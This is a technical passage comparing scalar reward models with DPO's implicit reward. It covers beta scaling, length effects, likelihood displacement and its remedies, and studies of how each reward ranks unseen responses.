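| Beta | Log-ratio difference for a 73% preference | Change in the relative odds of the two responses |
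|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 nats | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 1 nat | 2.7 times |
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 22,000 times |
| 0.05 | 20 nats | 490 million times |

Rafailov and colleagues tried these four values in their first experiments with DPO. Over 200 tokens, an average shift of only 0.05 nats per token produces a factor of 22,000, so that factor is less extreme than it appears.

The table shows where training should end if the data record how often raters disagree. With one label per pair, the actual shift also depends on when training stops. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that more tokens had large changes in probability when beta was smaller. For their Mistral model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.6% before DPO and 14.0% after DPO with a beta of 0.1. It peaked at 16.3% with a beta of 0.01 and fell to 12.4% at 0.005. A second model, Tulu 2, did best at 0.02 and produced degenerate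 text at 0.005.

An implicit reward is meaningful only together with its beta. Scoring the same trained policy with a beta of 0.2 instead of 0.1 doubles every reward, but this only changes the unit, since the policy's probabilities stay the same.

### How length changes the size

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats, a response of 200 tokens gains 10 nats and one of 400 tokens gains 20. At a beta of 0.1, their implicit rewards are 1 and 2. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that raters will prefer the longer response 73% of the time, even though the shift per token is the same. If the shift is −0.05 nats per token, the rewards are −1 and −2, and the model predicts that raters will prefer the shorter response 73% of the time.

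A scalar reward model can also learn to favour long responses, but its score comes from one hidden representation and doesn't automatically grow with the number of tokens. To measure the effect of length on the implicit reward, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to the log-ratios and lengths of responses that DPO policies wrote to held-out prompts. Length explained much more of the variation in the log-ratio for a model with 1 billion parameters than for models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion. It also explained more when training kept the policy close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or little freedom to move away from the reference model.

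One remedy is to divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens. Both responses in the example then score 0.05 nats per token. Beta must be much larger, since a score of 0.05 gives a reward of 1 only when beta is 20. After the division, the average score is also no longer a KL divergence, and the policy is generally no longer optimal for its own score under the RLHF objective.

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, divides by length and removes the reference model as well. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, include it among the methods they study. Its reward is

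$$\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

and its loss also asks for a minimum margin. This reward is never positive, since no log-probability is. A response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 scores −0.51 times beta at any length. Margins also don't start at zero, because the untrained model already finds some responses more likely than others.

Methods without a reference model need another way to keep the policy from degenerating. Liu and colleagues note that several of them add a term that raises the probability of the chosen response, while SimPO relies on length normalisation. They also tested a version of DPO that changed only the reward, using the plain log-probability instead, and it didn't outperform DPO with a well-chosen beta.

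### Doubling the margins

Scalar and implicit rewards differ most in what happens when their scale changes. If a developer doubles a scalar reward model's scores for responses A, B and C from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, the predicted chance that A beats B rises from 73% to 88%, but the policy's outputs don't change unless someone trains it on the new scores. Doubling beta during that training cancels the effect of the new scale.

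With an implicit reward, the margins can't double at a fixed beta and reference model unless the policy changes. Doubling a margin squares the ratio between policy and reference probabilities, so the new policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

In the example with a beta of 1, the probability of A rises from 78% to 92%, and the KL divergence from 0.19 to 0.43 nats. The new scores are 0.61, −1.39 and −3.39, each 0.29 lower than twice the old score. Doubling alone would give A a score of 0.90, above its limit of 0.69.

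Margins tend to grow too wide when each pair has only one label, and this is harder to correct in direct alignment than in RLHF. In RLHF, a developer can rescale the reward or choose a larger beta before training the policy. In direct alignment, training has already changed the policy by the time anyone sees the margins, so the developer has to choose a suitable beta in advance, stop training earlier or train again.

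### Why the chosen response's reward falls

During DPO training, the implicit reward of the chosen response often falls below zero, which means the policy has become less likely to write it. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards. Rewards of −1 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one give the same loss as 0.5 and −0.5.

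It can be correct for a chosen response's implicit reward to fall, because "chosen" only means better than one alternative. If raters compare B with C in the three-response example, they will usually choose B, but the optimal policy makes B less likely than the reference model does, because A is better. B's implicit reward is then −0.55 at a beta of 1 and −0.93 at a beta of 0.1.

In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues give a more general reason. Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If this works well, the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model, so their average implicit reward is close to −β times the forward KL divergence. This average starts at zero and has to fall as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a summarisation model this way, the rewards of both chosen and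 rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero.

This argument is weaker when both responses in each pair come from the reference model. The average reward over chosen and rejected responses together must then be negative, but the chosen ones are the better half and could still have positive rewards. The argument also doesn't show which responses gain the lost probability. In later work on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries at first improved as the chosen responses' rewards fell, and got worse only after a larger fall.

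### Where the probability goes

If the policy makes both responses in a pair less likely, other responses must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen responses' log-probability. They describe it as benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

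The first experiment tested DPO on a very simple task. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After one round of fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, each model was then trained with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Some of the tokens that gained |
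|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

A high starting probability can't fully explain why a chosen token's probability falls. A token that starts at 0.99 has almost no room to rise, so any large change has to be a fall, but Gemma's token started at 0.65 and had room to rise. Razin and colleagues also found similar falls without the initial fine-tuning.

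Their explanation relies on the output matrix, which has a separate list of weights for each token. Suppose only one dimension of the hidden representation matters, with a weight of 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", a training step moves the hidden representation by the difference between their weights, +0.5. The raw score of "No" then falls by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 0.75, so the margin grows as intended. But the raw score of "Yes" rises by 0.5, so the model also becomes more likely to answer "Yes".

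For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and the rejected response. The score is

$$H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

and a high value predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability. Similar responses therefore cause different problems for the two rewards. They give a linear head a weak gradient, whereas in a policy they can push down the response that raters preferred.

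The effect can be harmful. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding a term that raises the chosen response's probability.

Displacement can also occur in small models. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small recurrent network on one sequence, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made both sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

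### Penalties that limit the fall

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the RLHF objective, in which the penalty for departing from the reference model covers only responses in the dataset. For each of these responses, the penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, where $t$ is the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. The penalty is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, not at $t = 1$, where the two models agree. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy for the flawed objective therefore cuts the probability of every response in the dataset to 37% of its original value or less. The proof does not show that DPO training reaches this policy.

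Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces the log-ratio $\log t$ in the implicit reward with $(\log t)/t$, so a fall in a response's probability lowers its reward much more. At a beta of 0.1, a DPO reward of −1 requires the policy to cut a response's probability to 0.005% of its original value, while SquaredPO requires a cut to only 17%. Training can therefore create a margin without making either response extremely unlikely. Pipano and colleagues report that SquaredPO causes less displacement than DPO and performs competitively.

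Im and colleagues blame displacement on the missing normalising term in the DPO loss. Softmax keeps the policy's probabilities adding up to one throughout, as they point out, so the total can't change. What the loss leaves open is how the policy divides that total between the pair and all other responses. Their method, N-DPO, uses length-normalised log-ratios and adds the penalty

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi(y_c \mid x) + \bar\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)^2$$

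where $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The penalty discourages changes in the pair's total, even where the optimal policy would make them. For the pair of B and C at a beta of 1, the optimal policy cuts their total probability from 50% to 22%, because A is better than both.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. Some of these gains may come from the length normalisation. They found that a few tokens cause much of the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood. After ordinary DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5 nats, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. At a beta of 0.1, one such token lowers the reward of the whole response by 1. This helps explain how a policy can write better text while the chosen responses become much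 less likely, since it may be avoiding only a few of their words.

### Fixed targets for both rewards

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, set a target for each reward as well as for the margin. Their method, calibrated DPO, assigns every chosen response a reward of 1/2 and every rejected response −1/2. In nats, these targets are $1/(2\beta)$ and $-1/(2\beta)$. With $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the two log-ratios, the loss is

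$$-\log \sigma(g_c - g_r) + \left(g_c - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(g_r + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At a beta of 0.1, Cal-DPO's targets are 5 and −5 nats. When training starts, both log-ratios are zero, and the squared term pushes the chosen response's log-ratio up 20 times as hard as the logistic term does. Training is therefore mostly a regression of the two log-ratios towards their fixed targets.

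Xiao and colleagues describe this as matching the scale of the true rewards, but preference pairs don't contain those rewards. Every pair gets the same targets, however strongly raters agree. The targets also can't hold for all responses. If half of the reference model's output were good and scored 5 nats, and the other half were bad and scored −5, the policy's probabilities would add up to about 74 instead of 1. A training response can reach 5 nats only if its reference probability is below 0.7%. Most long responses meet this condition, but many short answers don't.

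The method kept the chosen responses' rewards positive and rising during training, while under DPO they fell below zero. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), following checkable instructions (IFEval) and science questions (ARC).

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 58.3% |
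| DPO | 21.8% | 1.4% | 10.5% | 61.3% |
| SLiC | 33.7% | 1.4% | 12.5% | 55.4% |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9% | 2.4% | 21.7% | 63.2% |

DPO made the model worse at mathematics, where the chosen response is often the correct solution and a fall in its probability is more likely to do harm. Cal-DPO avoided this, although SLiC came close to it on GSM8K without calibration. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred Cal-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 64.6% of the time, against 59.4% for DPO. DPO with an added term that only raises the chosen response's probability scored 55.3%, so Cal-DPO's gain probably didn't come just from making chosen responses more likely. Cal-DPO also leaves beta out of the logistic term, which makes it harder to attribute the gain to calibration alone.

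### A separate scale for each prompt

DPO uses one beta for all prompts, although raters agree more on some than on others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise scale $q(x)$, which divides the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. Win-or-lose labels can't determine this scale, because doubling both the rewards and $q$ leaves every probability unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues therefore use datasets in which raters also graded how strongly they preferred the winner. Their main method puts the following quantity into the logistic loss in place of the margin:

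$$\frac{\beta\,(g_c - g_r) - \tau k}{q(x)}$$

Here $k$ is the strength grade and $\tau$ converts it into units of reward. The grade sets how large the margin should be, and $q$ sets how sharply the loss changes as the margin moves above or below that level.

They prove when knowing this quantity for each comparison would determine the scale. Suppose $\tau$ is 1 and raters prefer A to B with strength 1, B to C with strength 1 and A to C with strength 2. These strengths are the differences between scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, so changes in the rewards can offset a change in the scale, and the scale remains unknown. If the strength for A over C is 1 instead, no set of scores fits. Adding the quantities for the first two comparisons and subtracting the quantity for the third cancels the rewards and leaves $-1/q$, which determines the scale.

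Most prompts in their data have only one pair, so they can't estimate each prompt's scale separately. Instead, they train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and use each one to compute implicit margins for the prompts it wasn't trained on. They then train a small network to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt. A prompt can get a large scale because raters disagree about it or because the auxiliary policies perform poorly on it. Varying response lengths also distort the scale, so the best version divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens.

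With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this version beat DPO on 65.3% of 800 test prompts, as scored by a scalar reward model. The same method with $q$ fixed at 1 beat DPO on 56.6%. Without length normalisation, learning the scale made little difference (55.8% against 54.8%), which fits the concern that length distorts the estimated scales. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-corrected win rate was 21.6% with learned scales, 17.8% with a fixed scale and 16.4% for DPO. All these results come from one random seed, and the auxiliary policies considerably increase the compute needed for training.

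## How well each reward ranks unseen responses

Training widens the margins on pairs that raters have already judged, but developers need scores for new responses, such as those a policy writes during RLHF. The usual test is accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random scores would average 50%. Accuracy doesn't depend on a reward's offset or scale, so it allows a fair comparison of two rewards with different units.

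### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

In 2024, Lin and colleagues trained both rewards on the same pairs, starting from the same three language models: Gemma with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Mistral with 7 billion. They trained separately on each of three datasets. Arena and HH-RLHF contain people's choices between chatbot answers, and UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's choices between answers from many models. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own training set and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracies averaged over the three language models.

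| Trained on | Familiar data, scalar | Familiar data, implicit | Other datasets, scalar | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

The scalar and implicit rewards were about equally accurate on data like their training data. Both were much less accurate on the other datasets, and the implicit reward's accuracy fell further. Across three random seeds for each combination of model and training set, the scalar model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on the familiar data and in over 90% on the other datasets. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's shortfall when the data shifted in this way averaged 3% and reached 7%.

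The 90% figure seems to be based on averages over the five unfamiliar datasets rather than on single tests. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the implicit reward was ahead in 4 of the 15 single tests, though never by much more than 1 percentage point. It fell furthest behind, by 5 points, when Lin and colleagues trained it on HH-RLHF and tested it on Nectar, a set of chat answers ranked by GPT-4.

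A new dataset changes both the prompts and the style of the responses, so two further experiments changed only one of these at a time. In the first, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama-3-8B models wrote new responses, which GPT-4 then judged. In the second, only the prompts changed: the reward models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The scalar model was more accurate than the implicit reward in both.

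The difference also affected the policies they trained with these scores. They started from a Gemma-2B policy already trained with DPO, sampled eight responses to each new prompt, and used one of the two rewards to pick the best and worst as a new preference pair for another round of DPO. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.09% to 13.86% after two rounds with the scalar model's labels, and to 11.13% with the implicit reward's. The policy therefore improved a little when trained on its own implicit reward, but it gained about 3.6 times as much from the scalar model's labels. They tested only one small model, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

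### New wording and new domains

Razin and colleagues found a larger gap on familiar data, and found the implicit reward ahead in some new domains. They trained both rewards on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Both rewards had the same learning rate and five passes through the data, after which each ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. Each test had 200 pairs. For some tests, GPT-4.1 reworded the held-out responses or translated them into French or Spanish. Other tests used pairs from new domains, mathematics and code.

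They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems. This time they used mathematics pairs from RewardBench to test the rewards on new wording, and chat and code to test them on new domains. The table also gives the size of the margins.

| Trained on | Test | Accuracy, scalar | Accuracy, implicit | Margin, scalar | Margin, implicit |
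|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.014 | 0.813 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| UltraFeedback | New domains | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.807 | 0.726 |
| RewardMATH | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.602 | 1.377 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.667 | 1.035 |
| RewardMATH | New domains | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.755 | 0.604 |

To compare margins across different scales, Razin and colleagues divided the average absolute difference between the two scores in a pair by the standard deviation of all the scores in that test. The result can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only when the same two scores recur in every pair. The scalar models had the larger margins in every row, which should help a policy learn faster.

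These margins ignore which response scored higher. On the mathematics pairs from RewardBench, the scalar models trained on UltraFeedback had an average margin of 1.09 but an accuracy of only 51.3%. Such a reward would give a policy a strong signal, but it would favour the worse response about half the time. The standard deviation also includes differences between prompts, which can make a reward's normalised margins look small even when it separates the responses to each prompt well.

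Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to new wording. The scalar models won all 18 comparisons on the paraphrased responses and most of those on the translated ones, but they had also won all 18 on the original responses, by larger margins. Rewording and translation cut the scalar models' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for the implicit reward. The scalar models kept about 65% of their advantage over guessing, which would give 50% accuracy, and the implicit reward kept about 70%. This suggests that, on chat data, the scalar models ranked reworded responses better mainly because they ranked all the responses better. Razin and colleagues answer that held-out responses to familiar kinds of prompts also express similar meanings in different words, so the implicit reward's lower robustness to new wording could explain the gap on familiar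 data too.

The difference is larger for mathematics, where the implicit reward's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 51.5% on new pairs while the scalar model's stayed near 99%. But these pairs come from RewardBench, and Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that the chosen solution in its mathematics pairs always puts the final answer in a box, while the rejected one always puts it under a heading. A reward can therefore do well by scoring boxed answers higher. When they swapped the two formats, the accuracy of leading reward models fell, in one case from above 95% to 73%.

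The same flaw affects the evidence in favour of the implicit reward. When Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, most of its lead in new domains came from these mathematics pairs, where it scored 73.7% against the scalar model's 51.3%. On RewardMATH, which also tests mathematics, both scored 59%. The implicit reward's lead on code is more convincing. It scored 83.0% against 75.4% after training on chat, and 74.0% against 60.4% after training on mathematics. This may be partly because a linear head gets weak gradients from similar responses, such as two nearly identical programs, but Razin and colleagues do not establish the cause.

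### Where the two studies disagree

On familiar UltraFeedback responses, the scalar model led by about 2 points in Lin and colleagues' experiments and by more than 10 in Razin and colleagues'. The most obvious difference is that Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 pairs of data, while Razin and colleagues used 2,000. Shi and colleagues had also found the scalar model ahead when data were scarce, so both results could be right for their own sample sizes.

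The studies also differ in tuning. Lin and colleagues chose the learning rate and number of passes separately for each reward, settling on one pass for the scalar model and two for DPO with a beta of 0.03. For Gemma-7B, the second pass raised the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out data from 78.1% to 80.5%. Razin and colleagues used a beta of 0.01 and the same recipe for both rewards. The pattern stayed the same when they tried higher and lower learning rates and betas with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so tuning probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

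The results for new domains are harder to reconcile. Lin and colleagues also tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on RewardBench, whose reasoning category contains the mathematics and code pairs that Razin and colleagues sampled.

| Trained on | Reasoning, scalar | Reasoning, implicit | All categories, scalar | All categories, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 62.0% | 73.6% | 56.3% | 60.1% |
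| HH-RLHF | 70.3% | 65.0% | 68.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 83.0% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 63.8% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the scalar model was 11 points ahead on reasoning in this comparison, whereas Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward ahead on both mathematics and code. After training on Arena, the smallest of the three datasets, the implicit reward was ahead by a similar margin on reasoning. The implicit reward may do better in new domains when training data are scarce, but three datasets and one small model can't establish this, and the datasets also differ in who judged the pairs. The results do show that neither reward is always better at reasoning outside its training data.

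### How one training step changes other scores

To explain why the rewards generalise differently, Razin and colleagues point to the effect described earlier: a training step on one pair also changes the scores of other responses, and for the implicit reward this depends on the individual tokens. If training changes only the last layer, the scalar reward for a new prompt $x'$ and response $y'$ changes by about

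$$\Delta r(x',y') \approx \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\; h(x',y')^\top (h_c - h_r)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The new response affects this only through its hidden representation.

For the implicit reward, the change is

$$\Delta \hat r(x',y') \approx \eta\,\beta^2\big(1-\sigma(\hat m)\big)\,(S_c - S_r)$$

where $S_c$ adds up contributions from every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in the chosen one:

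$$S_c = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} \rho_{kl}\; h(x', y'_{<k})^\top h(x, y_{c,<l})$$

and $S_r$ does the same for the rejected response. The coefficient $\rho_{kl}$ is where the tokens themselves come in. With $p'_k$ for the model's probabilities at position $k$ of the new response and $p_l$ for those at position $l$ of the chosen one, it is

$$\rho_{kl} = \mathbb{1}[y'_k = y_{c,l}] - p_l(y'_k) - p'_k(y_{c,l}) + \sum_t p'_k(t)\,p_l(t)$$

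The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. The next two terms are largest when both words would be likely in the same place, which is why the coefficient was negative for "film" and "movie" in the earlier example.

### What the theorem proves

Razin and colleagues proved this in a very simple setting. The hidden representations are fixed, every response is a single token, and both rewards can fit the training pairs perfectly. The test pairs contain only tokens that never appeared as responses in training. With a small enough learning rate, the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50%, however long training lasts.

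For example, suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with 40% probability each and "certainly" or "nope" with 10% each. Training on a preference for "yes" over "no" changes only those two tokens' weights in the output matrix. If the raw score of "yes" rises by 1 and that of "no" falls by 1, the probabilities become 76% for "yes", 10% for "no", and 7% each for "certainly" and "nope". The two unseen words lose the same share of their probability, so they have the same implicit reward and the test counts them as a tie.

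A scalar model can do better in this setting if the hidden representations are suitable. With enough training, its head points in the same direction as the shortest weight vector that separates every training pair by a margin of at least 1. The theorem guarantees that the scalar model correctly ranks every test pair that this vector ranks correctly. If "certainly" has a representation similar to that of "yes", it will score above "nope". But if the representations don't reflect meaning, the guarantee may cover few pairs or none.

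The theorem's assumptions are restrictive, because real training changes all the layers and real responses share most of their tokens with responses in the training data. Razin and colleagues also mention a more favourable result by Im and Li, who proved under similar conditions that implicit rewards can generalise to new prompts if the responses stay the same. The theorem therefore identifies a weakness with new tokens, but experiments are needed to measure how much it matters in practice.

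### The paraphrase test

In the clearest experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". Using four small language models and updating all the layers, they trained both rewards on 80 prompts to score agreement above disagreement. They then tested the rewards on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

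| Responses | Prompts | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The scalar models' success fits the theorem. For the instruction-tuned language models, the weights that best separated the training pairs also ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly, even when those weights were computed from the models' representations before training.

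The implicit reward ranked nearly every paraphrased pair the wrong way round, far worse than the 50% in the theorem. A shared first word may have helped push the scores in the wrong direction. Half of the disagreeing responses in training began with "My", and so did both of the agreeing paraphrases. Training made "My" less likely as an opening, which lowers the implicit reward of any response that starts with it. If so, the result would still be an example of the token-level sensitivity that Razin and colleagues describe, but it would depend on a coincidence of wording. With only eight different training responses, a single shared word can have a large effect. On ordinary chat data, the implicit reward's accuracy on paraphrases was 57.9%.

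They also tested two other possible causes, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback. A scalar model trained on the average of all token representations, instead of the last token's alone, still behaved like a scalar model. Leaving the reference model out of the implicit reward also made little difference to the pattern.

A third kind of reward also supports their explanation. The model is given the prompt and response in a template, with a question about whether the answer is correct, and the score is its probability of replying "Yes". This score comes from the same output matrix as an implicit reward, but the model computes it after reading the whole response. It reached 71.4% on familiar UltraFeedback responses, 66.6% on those with new wording and 61.6% in new domains, much closer to the scalar model's results than to the implicit reward's. How well a reward ranks unseen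 responses seems to depend on whether it uses a representation of the complete response or the probability of each of its words.

### Is generating harder than judging?

An alternative explanation is that a model with an implicit reward might judge responses less accurately if training has to teach it to write them as well. For many tasks, producing a good answer is harder than recognising one.

Swamy and colleagues developed a version of this idea from experiments on summarising Reddit posts. They trained three rewards on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia model: a scalar model, a sum of token log-probabilities without a reference model, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out pairs, the scalar model assigned the highest probability to the raters' choices, followed by the plain log-probabilities and then the implicit reward. That probability depends on the scale of the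 margins as well as on which response scores higher. The three rewards came in the same order when each was used to pick the best of many sampled summaries, a test that depends only on how the reward orders the summaries. Earlier studies had combined the move to token probabilities with the addition of a reference model. Swamy and colleagues tested the two changes separately and found that each made the reward worse.

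They argue that the scalar model has a simpler function to learn. In a maze, judging a finished path only requires checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to output the right direction at every square. An implicit reward is computed from the policy's token probabilities, so fitting it means learning the harder function. In line with this, a scalar model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better.

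In their main tests, they first trained a policy with offline DPO, that is, on the original preference pairs. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from it, used the scalar model to select the best and the worst, and ran DPO again on these new pairs. The second round improved the policy, although the scalar model had been trained on the same human choices. If it helped because judging is easier than writing, the benefit should disappear in tasks where both are equally hard. In one such task, the summaries had only two words, and the second round raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In the other, the second round brought no improvement. The true reward there was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary, so judging requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

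*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, similarly reports that good answers are generally harder to generate than to recognise, and that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit well. It also identifies the token probabilities themselves as a cause, because a large vocabulary with many rare words makes learning inefficient. It proposes removing the softmax from the implicit reward and using the raw token scores. In the formula for $\rho_{kl}$, this would leave only the matching term, so favouring one word would no longer push down its synonyms. Removing the softmax wouldn't help with words missing from the training data unless the hidden representations also changed.

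### The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the rival explanation on finding Hamiltonian cycles, a task in which generating an answer is much harder than judging one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds a valid one efficiently in every large network. The researchers trained both rewards on 1,000 networks of ten points, with a valid route as the chosen response and an invalid one as the rejected response.

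On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly and the scalar model 98.0%. But the policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes when prompted to write one for each of the 1,200 networks.

Their theory shows how this is possible. Suppose an implicit reward scores every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$. The policy's probability of giving a correct answer then need not exceed $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a margin of 1 at a beta of 0.1 puts the bound 22,000 times higher, at about one in 45 million. The policy could then rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still almost never generate a correct one. The bound is much looser at small betas. At 0.01, the value in the experiment, a margin of 1 allows a factor of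 $e^{100}$. But accurate ranking doesn't require such a wide margin, and a margin of 0.01 at the same beta gives a factor of only 2.7.

The policy's failure to generate a valid route is less striking than it sounds, because random guessing would almost never find one. A route through ten points can be written in only 20 of the 3.6 million possible orders. Even a policy a hundred times better than random guessing would have a fair chance of producing no valid route in 1,200 attempts. The argument still holds, because the policy was clearly much better at judging routes than at generating them.

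The experiment refutes the claim that an implicit reward must rank poorly whenever generating is hard. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language, because every route uses the same ten labels. New networks introduce no new words, so the weakness that Razin and colleagues blame for the gap does not arise. The preference labels were also free of errors, and 1,000 of them were enough for near-perfect accuracy. When data are scarce or noisy, an implicit reward could still be less accurate because it has to learn a more complex function, as in the analysis by Shi and colleagues.

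It also doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' main claim, which is about the policy that training produces. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating responses may explain why policies trained with RLHF often beat those trained with DPO. They reject it only as an explanation of ranking accuracy, and suggest that sensitivity to individual tokens might also harm DPO policies. The results on two-word summaries don't distinguish between these explanations, because shortening the responses also leaves fewer tokens for an implicit reward to be sensitive to.

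### Public models and leaderboards

A leaderboard compares finished models, which usually differ in their training data, their size and the language model they started from. The most accurate public reward models are scalar, but Swamy and colleagues note that developers often train these models on a wider range of data than people use for direct alignment. A higher score for a scalar model therefore isn't evidence that the type of reward made the difference.

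The scalar and DPO versions of Tulu 3, which both build on Llama-3.1-8B, come closer to a fair comparison. The table compares them on *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether rewards adapt to what a user asks for. For each task, Zhou and Li generated four responses in different styles, such as a terse formal one and a long casual one. They then wrote four versions of the prompt, each of which made a different response the right choice.

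| Test | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs: chat | 65.1% | 56.4% |
| Pairs: writing | 62.4% | 56.0% |
| Pairs: reasoning | 59.2% | 54.1% |
| Pairs: safety | 63.9% | 55.0% |
| Pairs: average | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| Best of four: average | 39.3% | 31.1% |

A reward that ignored the requested style and always ranked the four responses in the same order would get 50% of the pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time. The implicit reward did only slightly better. The effect of length on the log-ratio may partly explain this, because the right answer was sometimes the shortest response and sometimes the longest. The scalar model was better in every domain but still chose the wrong response more often than not. The best of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested scored only 49.3% on the best-of-four test. The scalar model and the implicit reward shared a starting point but may not have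 been trained on the same preference pairs or with the same settings, so this comparison is less controlled than those by Lin and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues.

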